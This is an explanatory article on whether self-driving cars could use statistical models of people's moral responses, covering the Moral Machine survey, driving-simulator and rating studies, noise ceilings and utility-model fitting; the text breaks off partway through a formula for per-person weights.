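# Using predicted human moral response to guide self-driving cars

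## How a car could consult a model of human moral response

In a self-driving car, software steers, accelerates and brakes, either with no human driver or with one who only supervises. Many times a second, the software chooses one of several possible manoeuvres. Some of these choices affect other people, by determining how much room a cyclist gets, who goes first where the road narrows or, very rarely, who gets hurt. One proposal for making such choices is to ask people what they think of the manoeuvres, fit a statistical model to their answers, and let the car consult the model.

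Such a model, called a response predictor, takes a description of the scene, s, and one action open to the car, a, and outputs a number, f(s, a). The number estimates the average response, meaning the mean or majority moral response of a stated group of people to that action in that scene. A response is a choice between outcomes, a rating of how acceptable the action is, or an emotion such as anger. The definition specifies the group because a model that accurately predicts the average response of cyclists in Utrecht may be inaccurate for lorry drivers in Texas.

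*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that simulates a vote among 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine, a website of dilemmas about crashing self-driving cars, based on the answers they gave there. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that Edmond Awad, who worked on the website and the voting system, had earlier called the website's purpose purely descriptive; using the answers to automate decisions came afterwards. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) used answers from the same website to infer how much weight individuals and groups give to features such as age, and presented the work as a step towards a car with human moral values. Both the voting system and this model rest on survey answers alone. Ariel Procaccia, a co-author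 of the voting system, told Axios that it was a proof of concept and not ready for deployment (*Researchers go after the biggest problem with self-driving cars*).

### From sensors to a manoeuvre

Many self-driving systems work in a loop. The software perceives the scene, generates candidate actions, predicts the outcome of each, scores them and executes the best. The controller is the part that chooses the action.

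*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs in production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, with a driver or safety tester ready to take over. Seven cameras and a laser scanner feed a neural network, which builds an overhead view of the surroundings and predicts how other road users will move. The network then proposes 32 trajectories, each made of 60 points covering the next six seconds, and gives each a confidence score. The car follows the highest-scoring trajectory only briefly, because the network makes a new plan ten times a second. The research planner in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) works in a similar way with 64 candidates, and learns to rank them from an evaluator that grades trajectories on six components.

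In Waymo's driverless cars, one learned model predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car, and a separate onboard layer then verifies them, according to the company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer tests each trajectory against physical constraints and traffic law, and acts as a backstop when a path would break a limit or risk a collision.

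A response predictor fits most easily into the scoring step. Let J(s, a) be the ordinary driving score of a candidate action, covering collision risk, progress and comfort. The controller could execute whichever candidate has the highest value of

J(s, a) + λ f(s, a)

where λ is a number, set by the designers, that fixes how much the predicted response counts. With λ at zero the car drives as it would have done anyway. At the other extreme f decides alone. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) describes that version: the car turns each alternative into a list of features, multiplies each feature by the weight that the surveyed population gives it, adds up the products and takes the alternative with the highest total.

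Some cars have no scoring step where a predictor could fit. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), a talk by Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI, describes a single network that takes in raw video and outputs the next steering and acceleration commands. In such a design, the predictor would have to reward the network during training for actions that people rate well. A predictor trained on human comparisons and used this way is a reward model. It influences how the car drives but does not have to be on board.

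### One scene through the loop

Suppose the car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-way road with a solid centre line. It can wait behind the cyclist, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the line and pass with plenty of room. The car's perception system measures distances, speeds and how far ahead the oncoming lane is visible, and its prediction system estimates the chance that the cyclist swerves or an oncoming car appears. The scores below are invented. J and f are both on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is 0.5.

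| Candidate action | Driving score J | Predicted average response f | J + 0.5f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the cyclist | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Pass closely in the lane | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Cross the line and pass widely | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.10 |

On the driving score alone, the car squeezes past, because that keeps up its speed and stays in lane. When the predicted response is included, the car crosses the line to pass wide. If a legal check like Waymo's first rules out any path that crosses a solid line, the car waits. That last result depends on λ. At λ = 0.3, the close pass scores 0.86 and waiting scores 0.81, so the car squeezes past. A survey can supply f, but somebody still has to decide how much f should weigh against progress and collision risk.

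One reason to learn f from people is that the trade-off can be hard for an engineer to write down. Elluswamy gives the example of a puddle on a two-way road. Cars should normally keep out of the oncoming lane, but here the lane is visibly empty and going round the puddle is plainly sensible. He finds it very hard to write code that weighs driving through the puddle against entering the other lane, and the right weighting changes from scene to scene. His argument supports learning from people in general, but it does not favour surveys over recordings of people driving, which is the source Tesla prefers.

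### Three different jobs

Most of the public discussion has concerned unavoidable collisions, where every possible action hurts someone. Noothigattu and colleagues meant their system only for these cases, when no technical measure could avoid the dilemma and no applicable legal rule could resolve it. More recently, *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) proposed a similarly restricted component, which overrides the rest of the car's software only when braking can no longer prevent a crash. It then chooses between holding course, swerving left and swerving right. The component learned from two people's preferences over 200 constructed scenarios and has not driven on a public road.

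A second job is to distribute small risks among road users. Giving a cyclist more room when passing moves some risk from the cyclist to oncoming traffic and the car's passengers. Any single pass will probably injure no one, but a fleet makes many thousands of them, so the choice of passing distance affects who gets injured. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* argues that automated cars normally make a sequence of decisions under uncertainty like this, and seldom face one stark choice between known outcomes.

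People also have views about ordinary driving manners, such as yielding, letting another car merge, or braking early enough that a pedestrian does not flinch, even though very little physical harm is at stake. For example, Elluswamy showed a Tesla waiting for the last of several chickens to cross a road, although there was no danger of hitting it.

The best recent figure for how often each arises bears only indirectly on collisions. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs for *WOD-E2E*, a Waymo dataset of rare and difficult driving scenes. Software flagged 0.1 per cent of the miles and human reviewers kept about 30 per cent of those, leaving roughly 0.03 per cent of the driving. These scenes include roadworks, animals on the road and cyclists losing control. Trained raters scored three possible trajectories in some of the scenes, and Xu and colleagues made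 sure that at least one scored above 6 out of 10, where 6 is the minimum for a safe and feasible path. Each of those scenes therefore had an acceptable way out, so the figure is not a rate of unavoidable collisions. PBS's *Can Autonomous Cars Learn to be Moral?* calls exact trolley-style situations unlikely, especially for cautious and law-abiding cars, but gives no rate.

A controller that replans ten times a second makes 36,000 choices an hour. If it compares 32 candidate trajectories each time, it scores more than a million an hour. Only some of those choices affect anyone outside the car, though on a busy street that could be a large share. If a response predictor ever proves useful in a car, it will probably be for these routine choices about small risks and manners, but the well-known datasets consist of dilemmas about death.

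### What the predictor learns from, and how to test it

That mismatch matters because a model is fitted only to its training data, the scenes, actions and human answers used to set its weights. It can reproduce those answers well and still fail on others. Researchers therefore keep some answers out of the training data and measure how often the model predicts them correctly, which is called a held-out test. Kim and colleagues, for example, had 13 judgments from each person, fitted their model to the first eight and tried to predict the remaining five.

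This is a fair test of whether the model has learned something about those people and those dilemmas. It cannot show how the model will do with a cyclist and a solid line, because the five held-out dilemmas came from the same website as the other eight. A distribution shift occurs when the scenes a model is used on differ in kind or frequency from those in its training data. Accuracy on the old kind of scene then no longer guarantees accuracy on the new. Xu and colleagues built a mild distribution shift into their driving benchmark by including some cities only in the test set.

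Surveys about moral response can leave much wider gaps. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) asked 89 Dutch university students to choose between actions of an automated vehicle, then fitted a model that a car could in principle use to compare its options. The options differed in six respects: physical harm, psychological harm, moral responsibility, legality, environmental harm, and whether the person affected had already had the chance of a full life. The researchers chose these six from a longer list that included delay. They also never asked students to choose between an action causing serious injury or death and one causing minor injury or no harm, because they expected people to avoid the worse injury every time. Both decisions make sense for the study's purpose, but passing a cyclist means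 weighing a few seconds' delay against a small chance of a terrible injury, and nobody in the study answered a question of that kind. Gros and colleagues call for validation against real-world behaviour or realistic simulation.

### Approval is not rightness

Even a predictor that passed every such test would establish only what people approve of. Asking the people in this group can test the factual claim that most of them would approve of the wide pass, but the moral claim that the wide pass is right needs an argument that the survey does not contain. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) observes that the voting system's designers claim only that its decisions are "credible" and do not equate credible with ethical.

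A model of people's moral preferences can conflict with its designers' ethical rule. Mbrice and colleagues specified a utilitarian rule, to choose the action with the fewest casualties, and separately trained their controller on what two raters preferred. The trained controller followed the rule in only 42.5 per cent of the test scenarios, which the researchers attributed to the raters favouring self-sacrifice. Two raters are far too few to reveal what people in general prefer. Still, the result shows how a model could predict its raters accurately and break its designers' rule, and measuring its accuracy would not settle whether the designers should trust the raters or the rule. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) reports a different approach from one researcher, who holds that the social contract already governing human drivers should apply to automated vehicles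 too.

### Whether any car on the road does this

Waymo's two posts, Elluswamy's talk and the paper by Ren and colleagues describe several related techniques, but no predictor of moral response in a car on public roads.

Waymo has a learned Critic that evaluates driving in logs and in simulation and supplies the rewards and penalties from which the driving model learns. Waymo lists safety, compliance with traffic law, smooth progress and comfortable braking among the Critic's criteria. The company also uses feedback from riders and communities, a kind of human response, to find behaviour worth improving, but it does not mention a model that predicts that feedback for each candidate action. Xu and colleagues' ratings are closer in form to what such a model would predict, since trained raters scored trajectories from 0 to 10. The raters followed a fixed scheme, deducting two points for a fault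 in safety, legality or reaction time and one for needless braking or inefficiency. A high score means competent driving, and Xu and colleagues used the scores to test driving models outside the car.

Tesla makes the strongest claim about values. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes Elluswamy as writing that self-driving cars constantly face "mini-trolley problems" and that training on human data aligns their values with those of humans. That data records what drivers do. When a driver passes a cyclist too closely, the data includes the pass but not what the cyclist thought of it, so a model trained on it could learn a habit that many people resent.

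Ren and colleagues describe a system that learns from a human reaction to the car's own behaviour, a supervising driver taking over. They trained a scorer on 11,162 takeovers to give low scores to the trajectories that led up to them, then used it to correct the driving model's training targets. In simulations reconstructed from real scenes, the overall success rate rose from 70.87 to 81.60 per cent. The scorer never runs in the car. Drivers may also take over because of fear, impatience or a missed turning as easily as moral disapproval, and over a third of the raw takeover logs concerned navigation.

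Three companies are not the whole industry, and a manufacturer could use a response predictor without publishing the fact.

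## Which human responses are measured, and how the question changes them

Researchers must decide which human responses to measure before they can fit a model to predict them. Most have asked people who should die in an unavoidable crash. Others have had people drive a simulated car or rate a crash that has already happened, or have recorded their faces and brain activity. These methods produce different responses, sometimes widely different, and a model fitted to one kind of response will bring the peculiarities of that kind into the car's decisions.

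### The Moral Machine survey

The largest collection of answers comes from the Moral Machine, the website that supplied the data for the voting system described earlier. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million visitors from 233 countries and territories. A visitor sees two pictures of a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. In one, the car stays on course and kills one group, and in the other, it swerves and kills a different group. The visitor answers the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking one of the pictures. This is a forced-choice dilemma, because the visitor must pick one of two harmful outcomes.

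Each session has 13 dilemmas, one of them entirely random. The other 12 include two for each of six contrasts: humans against pets, more characters against fewer, young against old, women against men, fit against unfit, and high against low social status. The software also randomly varies which group dies if the car does nothing, whether a group is in the car or on the crossing, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Each side has one to five characters, drawn from a set of 20 that includes a baby, a doctor, a criminal and a dog. In their supplement, Awad and colleagues count about 26 million possible dilemmas, excluding the entirely random ones.

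The visitors selected themselves. Fewer than half a million of them filled in the optional questions about age, income, politics and religion, and Awad and colleagues warn that the sample may not match the population of any country. They describe it as close to the population of internet-connected, tech-savvy people interested in driverless cars. This group may well buy the first driverless cars, but people outside it will also have to cross the road in front of those cars.

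To compare the nine factors, Awad and colleagues calculated an average marginal component effect for each. This is the mean change in the probability that a group is spared when one factor changes and everything else varies as it did in the survey. For age,

effect = P(spared | group is young) − P(spared | group is old)

where both probabilities are averages over all the combinations of the other factors. The value for age is 0.49. One group in each age dilemma is always the younger, and exactly one group survives, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Visitors therefore spared the younger group in roughly 75 per cent of cases and the older group in 25. The table gives all nine effects as Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, list them, with the same conversion in the last column.

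| Preference | Effect | Approximate share of choices in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More characters over fewer | 0.51 | 76% |
| Young over old | 0.49 | 75% |
| Legal over illegal crossers | 0.35 | 68% |
| Higher over lower status | 0.35 | 68% |
| Fit over unfit | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

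These worldwide averages hide differences between countries, some of them large. They also depend on the mix of dilemmas that the website generated. Awad and colleagues later added a few dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, such as men against men, but left them out of the main results. They expect that giving these dilemmas equal weight would halve the effects of the five factors concerned, although nobody's moral views would have changed. An effect of 0.49 summarizes one survey, so a designer cannot simply copy it into a controller as the weight of youth. The survey also left no doubt about who the characters were or whether they would die, whereas a real car has to act on probabilities of both.

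### Choices at the wheel

People who click on a picture are judging what a car should do. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, instead measured what people do when they drive. In virtual reality, 189 participants drove a car toward different human figures standing in each of two lanes, and the researchers recorded which lane each participant took.

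When one adult stood in one lane and two or six stood in the other, 7 of the 189 participants drove at the larger group. When the larger group had four adults, 12 did. So 94 to 96 per cent of choices spared the larger group, compared with about 76 per cent in the Moral Machine. Part of the difference is probably because Faulhaber and colleagues used identical standing adults in these trials. A larger group in the Moral Machine might include criminals or pets, or might be crossing on a red light, so a visitor could have other reasons to sacrifice it.

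Participants also spared younger figures over older ones. The researchers thought height might explain this, so they added kneeling adults as a check. Participants were somewhat more likely to spare an adult who was kneeling, but they still spared children over kneeling adults. Moving the single figure onto a pavement made little difference, even though drivers learn to keep off pavements.

In the last set of trials, the only alternative to hitting a group was to drive off a cliff. About half of the participants drove off the cliff however small the group was, and in a simple model of the whole sample, the tipping point was between four and five people. Some participants said afterwards that the car had seemed too slow to kill anyone, so they had weighed their own certain death against other people's injuries, which was not the dilemma the researchers intended. Virtual reality makes the situation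 more vivid, but it also lets participants form their own beliefs about the outcome, and anyone fitting a model to their choices would mistake those beliefs for moral preferences.

### The same act by a driver and by a car

Unlike a choice between two pictures, a rating can capture how strongly people approve or disapprove of an action. It also lets researchers keep the act the same and change who performs it. In *Humans, machines, and double standards*, Mayer, Buchner and Bell (2023) showed participants crashes in which a vehicle had either hit an obstacle, killing the person inside, or hit one, two or five pedestrians. One group read that a human was driving and another that the vehicle drove itself. Everyone rated the act from 1 (very reprehensible) to 6 (very justifiable).

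In the first experiment, with 360 participants, the human driver's acts averaged 3.64 and the car's 3.18. In the second, with 755, the averages were 3.39 and 2.86. The researchers also tested a version of the car that they called "Alina" and introduced as an intelligent driving system. Its acts averaged 3.11, so giving the car a first name closed almost half of the gap.

Ratings of human drivers can still be useful for training a car's predictor, depending on how the controller uses them. In the second experiment, participants rated killing the occupant about 1.2 points above killing pedestrians whether a human or an unnamed car was driving, but they rated every action about half a point lower when the car was driving. If a controller adds λf to the driving score of every candidate action, subtracting the same amount from every f doesn't change the ranking. It can, however, change which actions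 pass a fixed threshold. If a designer excluded any action with a predicted rating below 3.5, killing the occupant to save one pedestrian would pass with ratings of human drivers (3.79) and fail with ratings of cars (3.24).

The first experiment gives some reason to doubt that the penalty is constant, because the car lost 0.65 points for killing its occupant and only 0.26 for killing pedestrians. Mayer and colleagues regard the difference as negligible because it disappeared in the larger second experiment.

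### Emotions, faces and brain activity

The penalty is not constant when the measure is reported emotion. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, Dong, You and Li (2025) had participants read about a car that loses control after another vehicle hits it from behind. Either an experienced driver or an autonomous system decided what the car did next. In the first experiment (254 people), the car could stay in lane and kill two pedestrians or turn and kill one. In the second (269 people), turning sent the car over a cliff and killed the driver. After learning the decision, participants rated the intensity of ten emotions from 1 to 5: gratitude, elevation (the uplift of watching someone act well), pride, sympathy, contempt, anger, disgust, shame, guilt and fear.

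When the driver died to save two pedestrians, participants reported more contempt, anger, disgust and fear towards the autonomous system than towards a human who had made the same choice. When the driver survived and the pedestrians died, participants reported less contempt and anger towards the system than towards the human, and more gratitude. A predictor trained on anger at human drivers could therefore rank a car's options in the wrong order. Adding a constant to its predictions would not fix this, because anger at the system was higher than anger at the human for one action and lower for the other.

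Dong and colleagues also asked how permissible people found the decision-maker, once before the outcome and once after it. In the cliff experiment, participants who saw the human driver save himself rated him 4.03 out of 5 beforehand and 2.92 afterwards. The rating for an autonomous system that made the same choice rose from 2.24 to 2.77. Participants distrusted the machine much more at first, but most of that difference disappeared once they had seen the outcome. Designers who want to predict how the public will react to a crash need the second rating, because the first mostly reflects whom people would rather have in charge.

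All of these are self-reports, and people may report what they think they ought to feel. Kuhn, Reit and colleagues (2024), in *Let the Driver off the Hook*, tried to avoid this by taking physical measurements. Their 33 participants, all from a university environment, first spent eight minutes in a simulator of a fully autonomous car. They then sat at a computer and imagined being in such a car when a child ran into the road after a ball. They saw three outcomes in random order, alongside a neutral one: the car hit an oncoming lorry and killed the participant, swerved and killed an elderly person on the pavement, or carried on and killed the child.

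For 12 participants, software estimated seven basic emotions from webcam video of their faces. The other 21 wore electrodes that compared electrical activity on the left and right sides of the front of the brain, a difference that some neuroscientists treat as a sign of positive or negative feeling. The researchers could not take both measurements from one person because the electrodes require a still face. On the questionnaire, reported emotions, well-being and willingness to use such a car all differed between the outcomes. The face and brain recordings showed no statistically significant differences, which Kuhn and colleagues attribute to the small groups.

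With 12 and 21 people, a real effect could easily have gone undetected, so the result does not rule out a physical reaction. But there is still no evidence that physiological recordings can distinguish one crash outcome from another, and a training target would have to do at least that. Participants also reacted to outcomes described on a screen after the simulated ride had ended, so even a clear signal would have been weak evidence of how passengers react in traffic.

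### Perspective, time and small details

*Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) provides the most systematic evidence on how the question changes people's answers. It reports seven studies in the United States and Denmark, covering over 12,000 decisions. Participants chose whether a self-driving car should kill a pedestrian or its passenger. The researchers told them to imagine being the pedestrian, the passenger or an observer, and gave them either five seconds to decide or, in the online studies, thirty.

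In the first study, 21.5 per cent of the hurried participants sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 36.5 per cent of those with more time. Imagined position mattered less. Of those who imagined themselves as the pedestrian, 22.8 per cent sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 32.4 per cent of those who imagined themselves as the passenger. When there were two passengers and one pedestrian, time had a large effect on people who imagined themselves as the pedestrian. Only 4.3 per cent sacrificed the pedestrian when hurried, compared with 60.0 per cent when given more time. The study averaged fewer than 50 people per condition, so the exact size of that difference is not very reliable.

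The way the researchers separated fast answers from slow ones also has a weakness. The online software could not enforce the time limit, and in the first study Frank and colleagues excluded about a quarter of the participants for answering too slowly or too quickly. People who answer fast by temperament may differ morally from people who do not, so the exclusions make it hard to separate the effect of time pressure from that of temperament. The seventh study avoids most of this problem. In a Danish laboratory, 128 people made 84 decisions each, and the software accepted only answers within the limit. Taking the observer's position, they sacrificed pedestrians in 38.75 per cent of hurried decisions and 49.62 per cent of unhurried ones. Time pressure still had an effect in this study, but a smaller one.

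Slower answers seem better for teaching a car how to act, because a computer doesn't need the shortcuts people take when they have five seconds to answer, and a company setting a policy in advance has months to think. But a bystander's first reaction to a real crash will probably resemble the fast answers, so those might be better for predicting public anger.

Details that seem morally irrelevant had effects of a similar size. Moving the passenger from the front seat to the back roughly doubled the odds that participants would sacrifice the pedestrian, though the car was driving itself in both pictures. Frank and colleagues think that people held whoever sat in the "driver's" seat partly responsible. In another study, participants seemed more protective of a pedestrian shown crossing at a red light, contrary to what the researchers expected. The researchers concluded that participants might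 have thought the red light was for the car. When the seventh study used a clearer picture, crossing on red multiplied the odds that participants would sacrifice the pedestrian by 3.6. A model fitted to responses to the earlier picture would have predicted that people are more protective of pedestrians who cross on red.

### A third answer, and the car one would buy

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not say that age or gender should make no difference. Bigman and Gray, in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), argue that this omission produced much of the apparent wish to treat lives unequally. They asked people how to program self-driving cars, first with two options and then with a third option of treating both groups equally. Paulo and colleagues report that 96.1 per cent preferred to save children over elderly people when there were two options, but with the third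 option, 77.3 per cent chose equal treatment and only 22.2 per cent still chose the children.

The wording probably inflated that result, since equal treatment was the only option that did not mention killing. Bigman and Gray changed the wording in a second study with 843 Americans. The share choosing to treat young and old equally fell to 61.1 per cent, while 38.8 per cent chose to save the young. The preference for saving more lives held up much better, with 81.6 per cent still choosing the larger group.

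Awad and colleagues replied with previously unpublished data. After a session, the website had offered some visitors sliders that showed the preferences implied by their choices and let them correct those preferences. Of 585,531 people, over 99 per cent moved at least one slider, so they could have expressed indifference by moving it to the middle. The preferences for sparing humans, larger groups, the young and the law-abiding stayed strong. Paulo and colleagues object that people who have just made 13 choices may not want to contradict themselves. They add that nobody knows what respondents understood by equality. It could mean ignoring personal traits and staying on course, or it could mean choosing at random, which would kill the larger group about half the time.

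Present evidence suggests that the preference for saving more people persists when the question format changes, while the preference for saving the young depends heavily on the format. A model fitted to forced choices cannot show this difference, because the people in its training data could not decline the comparison.

Approving of a rule is also different from wanting it in one's own car. Frank and colleagues summarise earlier work by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues, in which people favoured cars that minimise total deaths but wanted a car for themselves that would protect them and their families. Both answers can be sincere. A manufacturer that trains on buyers' preferences will get a car more protective of its occupants than a regulator that trains on citizens' approval, even if both survey the same people.

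### The noise ceiling

However well a model fits, it cannot predict disagreement away. Suppose a share p of people choose option A in a given dilemma. A model that knows only the dilemma does best by always predicting the majority answer, and it will then be right about a randomly chosen person with probability

max(p, 1 − p)

The average of this figure over all the test dilemmas is the noise ceiling for predicting individual choices. In Faulhaber and colleagues' trials with one adult against two, the ceiling is about 96 per cent, so 90 per cent accuracy would be poor. In Frank and colleagues' first study, it is 63.5 per cent for people with time to think and 78.5 per cent for people in a hurry, so the timer alone moves it by 15 points. Accuracy figures from different surveys therefore mean little without the ceiling for each.

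A model that uses information about the individual, such as earlier answers, can exceed this ceiling. Its accuracy is still limited by how consistently each person answers, and measuring that requires asking the same people the same dilemma twice. The Moral Machine survey cannot provide this measurement because visitors almost never see the same dilemma again. Awad and colleagues assume in their analysis that a person would give the same answer at any point in the session. Mayer and colleagues showed each of six scenarios four times, varying the positions on the road, but report only average ratings. Frank and colleagues' laboratory participants answered the same 28 dilemmas three times, but from a different perspective each time, so a changed answer may reflect the new perspective rather than inconsistency.

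Faulhaber and colleagues came closest to measuring how consistent each person's answers are. They tested how well a single threshold could describe each driver's decisions, for example "take the pavement once there are three or more people on the road". Only 2.56 per cent of the pavement decisions and about 5 per cent of the cliff decisions would have had to change for everyone to fit such a rule perfectly, so people were evidently not answering at random. But the dilemmas were simple, closely related and answered in one sitting, so the figures don't show whether the same people would decide the same way a month later.

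The rate at which people repeat their answers can differ from the highest accuracy a model could reach. If a person chooses A with probability q on each occasion, independently of the last, the chance of giving the same answer twice is q² + (1 − q)², while the best possible accuracy for that person is the larger of q and 1 − q. With q at 0.9, the person repeats the answer 82 per cent of the time, but a model could be right 90 per cent of the time, so using the repeat rate as the limit would set it too low. Memory can make the estimate too high instead, because people who recall their first answer may repeat it to be consistent.

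A response predictor for a car normally aims to predict the average response, so disagreement between individuals matters less. The remaining noise depends on how many people are asked. If 60 per cent of a population favour an action, a sample of 100 will typically miss that figure by about five percentage points, and a sample of 2,500 by about one. Even the Moral Machine has too few answers to some dilemmas to measure the average this precisely. Its generator can produce about 8,300 different age dilemmas and about 21 million that set more characters against fewer, and each session of 13 dilemmas includes two of each kind. On average, there are several hundred answers per age dilemma, but fewer than one answer for every three dilemmas that set more characters against fewer. Most dilemmas of the second kind therefore have no measured average response, and a model has to infer it from similar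 cases.

The ceiling accounts only for random variation in responses. Leaving the equality option out of a survey shifts every respondent's answer in the same way, so a model can reach the ceiling and still mispredict what people would say if asked differently.

### What a designer chooses with the target

The car behind the cyclist can wait, pass closely or pass wide. If the designer trains the predictor on people's choices among these manoeuvres, the answers will rank all three but will not show whether the best is excellent or only the least bad. They therefore give little guidance on how much driving score the car should give up for it. When using choices, the designer must also decide whether to allow "no preference" as an answer.

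Ratings give each candidate action its own number, as the sum J + λf requires, but the designer must decide who is driving in the description and from whose position people judge. An average over passengers, cyclists and bystanders is not neutral, because it depends on how many of each the survey includes. In their online studies, Frank and colleagues found that people told only to observe answered almost as passengers did, perhaps because most of them often used cars. Asking the general public may therefore under-represent pedestrians' views.

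Emotions may come closest to what a company fears after a bad manoeuvre, but a controller needs one number. Dong and colleagues measured ten emotions, so somebody would have to decide how much gratitude offsets how much contempt. Sympathy is especially difficult because it responds to suffering and can be strong even after an accident that nobody could have prevented. A car that learned to avoid causing sympathy would be avoiding harm, which J already covers, rather than wrongdoing.

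For a first system, ratings of a car's actions by people in several road positions seem the most workable target. The controller can use these ratings without converting them, and a respondent who thinks two manoeuvres are equally acceptable can give them the same score.

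## Models fitted to human judgments

Ratings may suit a car best, but researchers have fitted most of their models to choices between two outcomes. Nearly all of these are utility models. A utility model gives each outcome a score, U, by multiplying each feature of the outcome by a weight and adding up the products:

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + wₙxₙ

A feature x might be the number of people hurt, or it might be 1 if the car breaks a traffic law and 0 if it does not. The weight w sets how much the feature counts for or against the outcome. The model then turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a respondent picks outcome A over outcome B:

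P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U_A − U_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make people's actual answers as probable as possible. Engineers and regulators can read the weights and argue about them, which is much harder with a neural network. But the model simply adds up the features, so breaking a traffic law counts equally against the car whether or not it puts anyone in danger.

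### Thirty scenarios and 87 people

Gros and colleagues carried out every step of building such a model. Of their 89 participants, 87 passed the attention checks. Software generated 30 scenarios, 12 of them severe (serious injury or death) and 18 mild (minor injury or none). Each participant saw 24 scenarios and, for each one, chose between two actions by the vehicle or no action. This produced 2,088 answers, of which only 3.4 per cent were for no action.

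The fitted model decides in two stages. If one option belongs to the mild group and the other to the severe group, a fixed rule picks the mild one. If both belong to the same group, a utility model compares them on the six attributes, using separate weights for each group. Nobody in the main study had to choose between a mild option and a severe one, so the fixed rule is based on observations from a ten-person pilot.

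The weights for severe and mild scenarios differ a good deal. Hurting someone who bears no responsibility for the danger lowers an option's score by 1.90 in severe scenarios and by 0.72 in mild ones. High environmental damage lowers it less in severe scenarios (0.60) than in mild ones (1.00).

Here is one severe choice, using the published weights. The two options are equal in everything the table leaves out.

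| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Severe injury: 0.455 | Death: −0.697 |
| Psychological harm | Moderate distress: −0.992 | Severe trauma: −1.539 |
| Sum | −0.537 | −2.236 |

Option A leads by 1.70, so the probability that a participant picks it is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.70)), or about 0.85. This calculation leaves out the third option and a small constant that favours whichever action came first on the page.

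Every action in a severe scenario caused either a severe injury or a death, so the answers determine only the difference between the two weights, which is 1.15. Adding the same number to both weights would leave the choice between A and B unchanged, so the positive weight for severe injury doesn't mean that participants liked it.

Other weights are harder to explain away. A severe traffic violation by the vehicle lowers an action's score by 1.87 compared with a fully legal action, more than the difference between injury and death. The model predicts that, with everything else equal, 67 per cent of people would choose a legal action that kills someone over an illegal one that severely injures someone. Yet when Gros and colleagues asked which attributes a vehicle should always consider, every participant named physical harm and only 13 per cent named legality.

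The likely cause is the small number of scenarios. The estimated weights for moderate and severe violations have a correlation of 0.93, so the data determine the difference between those two far better than the difference between either of them and legal driving. Correlations were stronger than 0.8 for 13 pairs of weights in the severe model and 30 pairs in the mild model. Estimates become correlated when a survey seldom varies two features separately, and 12 scenarios leave little room to vary six attributes, though Gros and colleagues interpret some of these correlations as links between moral ideas in people's minds.

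### What 63.8 per cent measures

To deal with this, the researchers cut each model from more than 20 parameters to about 14 before testing it, so the reported accuracy applies to the smaller models, not to the weights in the example above. They used five-fold cross-validation, dividing the data into five parts, fitting the model to four, predicting the fifth, and repeating this until each part had served as the test. With answers for the third option excluded, the models predicted 63.8 per cent of choices correctly on average, and individual folds ranged from 57.5 to 66.6 per cent.

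The meaning of that figure depends on whether the researchers split the data by individual answer or by scenario, which the paper does not report. About 70 people answered each scenario, so under a split by answer, the model would have been trained on roughly 56 answers to each scenario and tested on the other 14. This measures how well a model can predict new people's answers to scenarios already in the training data. A self-driving car would need predictions for new scenarios, and testing those would mean keeping whole scenarios out of the training data. Holding out a fifth of the 12 severe scenarios would have left nine or ten from which to estimate about 14 parameters, which is barely workable, so a split by individual answer seems more likely.

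The model's 63.8 per cent looks better when compared with the noise ceiling. Gros and colleagues measured agreement between participants with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and got 0.29. If participants chose the first and second action about equally often, two people answering the same scenario agreed roughly 64.5 per cent of the time. The ceiling is then at most 77 per cent, if every scenario split people 77 to 23, and could be as low as 64.5 per cent, if people were unanimous on some scenarios and evenly divided on the rest. So the model may have been close to the ceiling or 13 points below it. A list of the most popular answer to each scenario would probably have done at least as well, but it could not predict answers to a scenario that nobody had answered.

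Gros and colleagues also report rho-squared, a measure of fit that compares the model with one that gives all three options equal chances. They call the fit strong, with values of 0.43 for severe scenarios and 0.46 for mild ones. Much of it comes from how rarely people chose the third option, no action. A model that used only that rate and gave the other two options equal chances would score about 0.25.

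### A set of weights for each person

With one set of weights for everybody, the model treats disagreement between people as noise. Kim and colleagues gave each visitor to the Moral Machine a personal set of weights on 18 features, such as young, doctor or crossing illegally. Thirteen answers are too few to estimate 18 weights for one person, so they used a hierarchical Bayesian model, in which what the model learns about a group fills in what it does not know about an individual. It assumes that

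wᵢ ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g)

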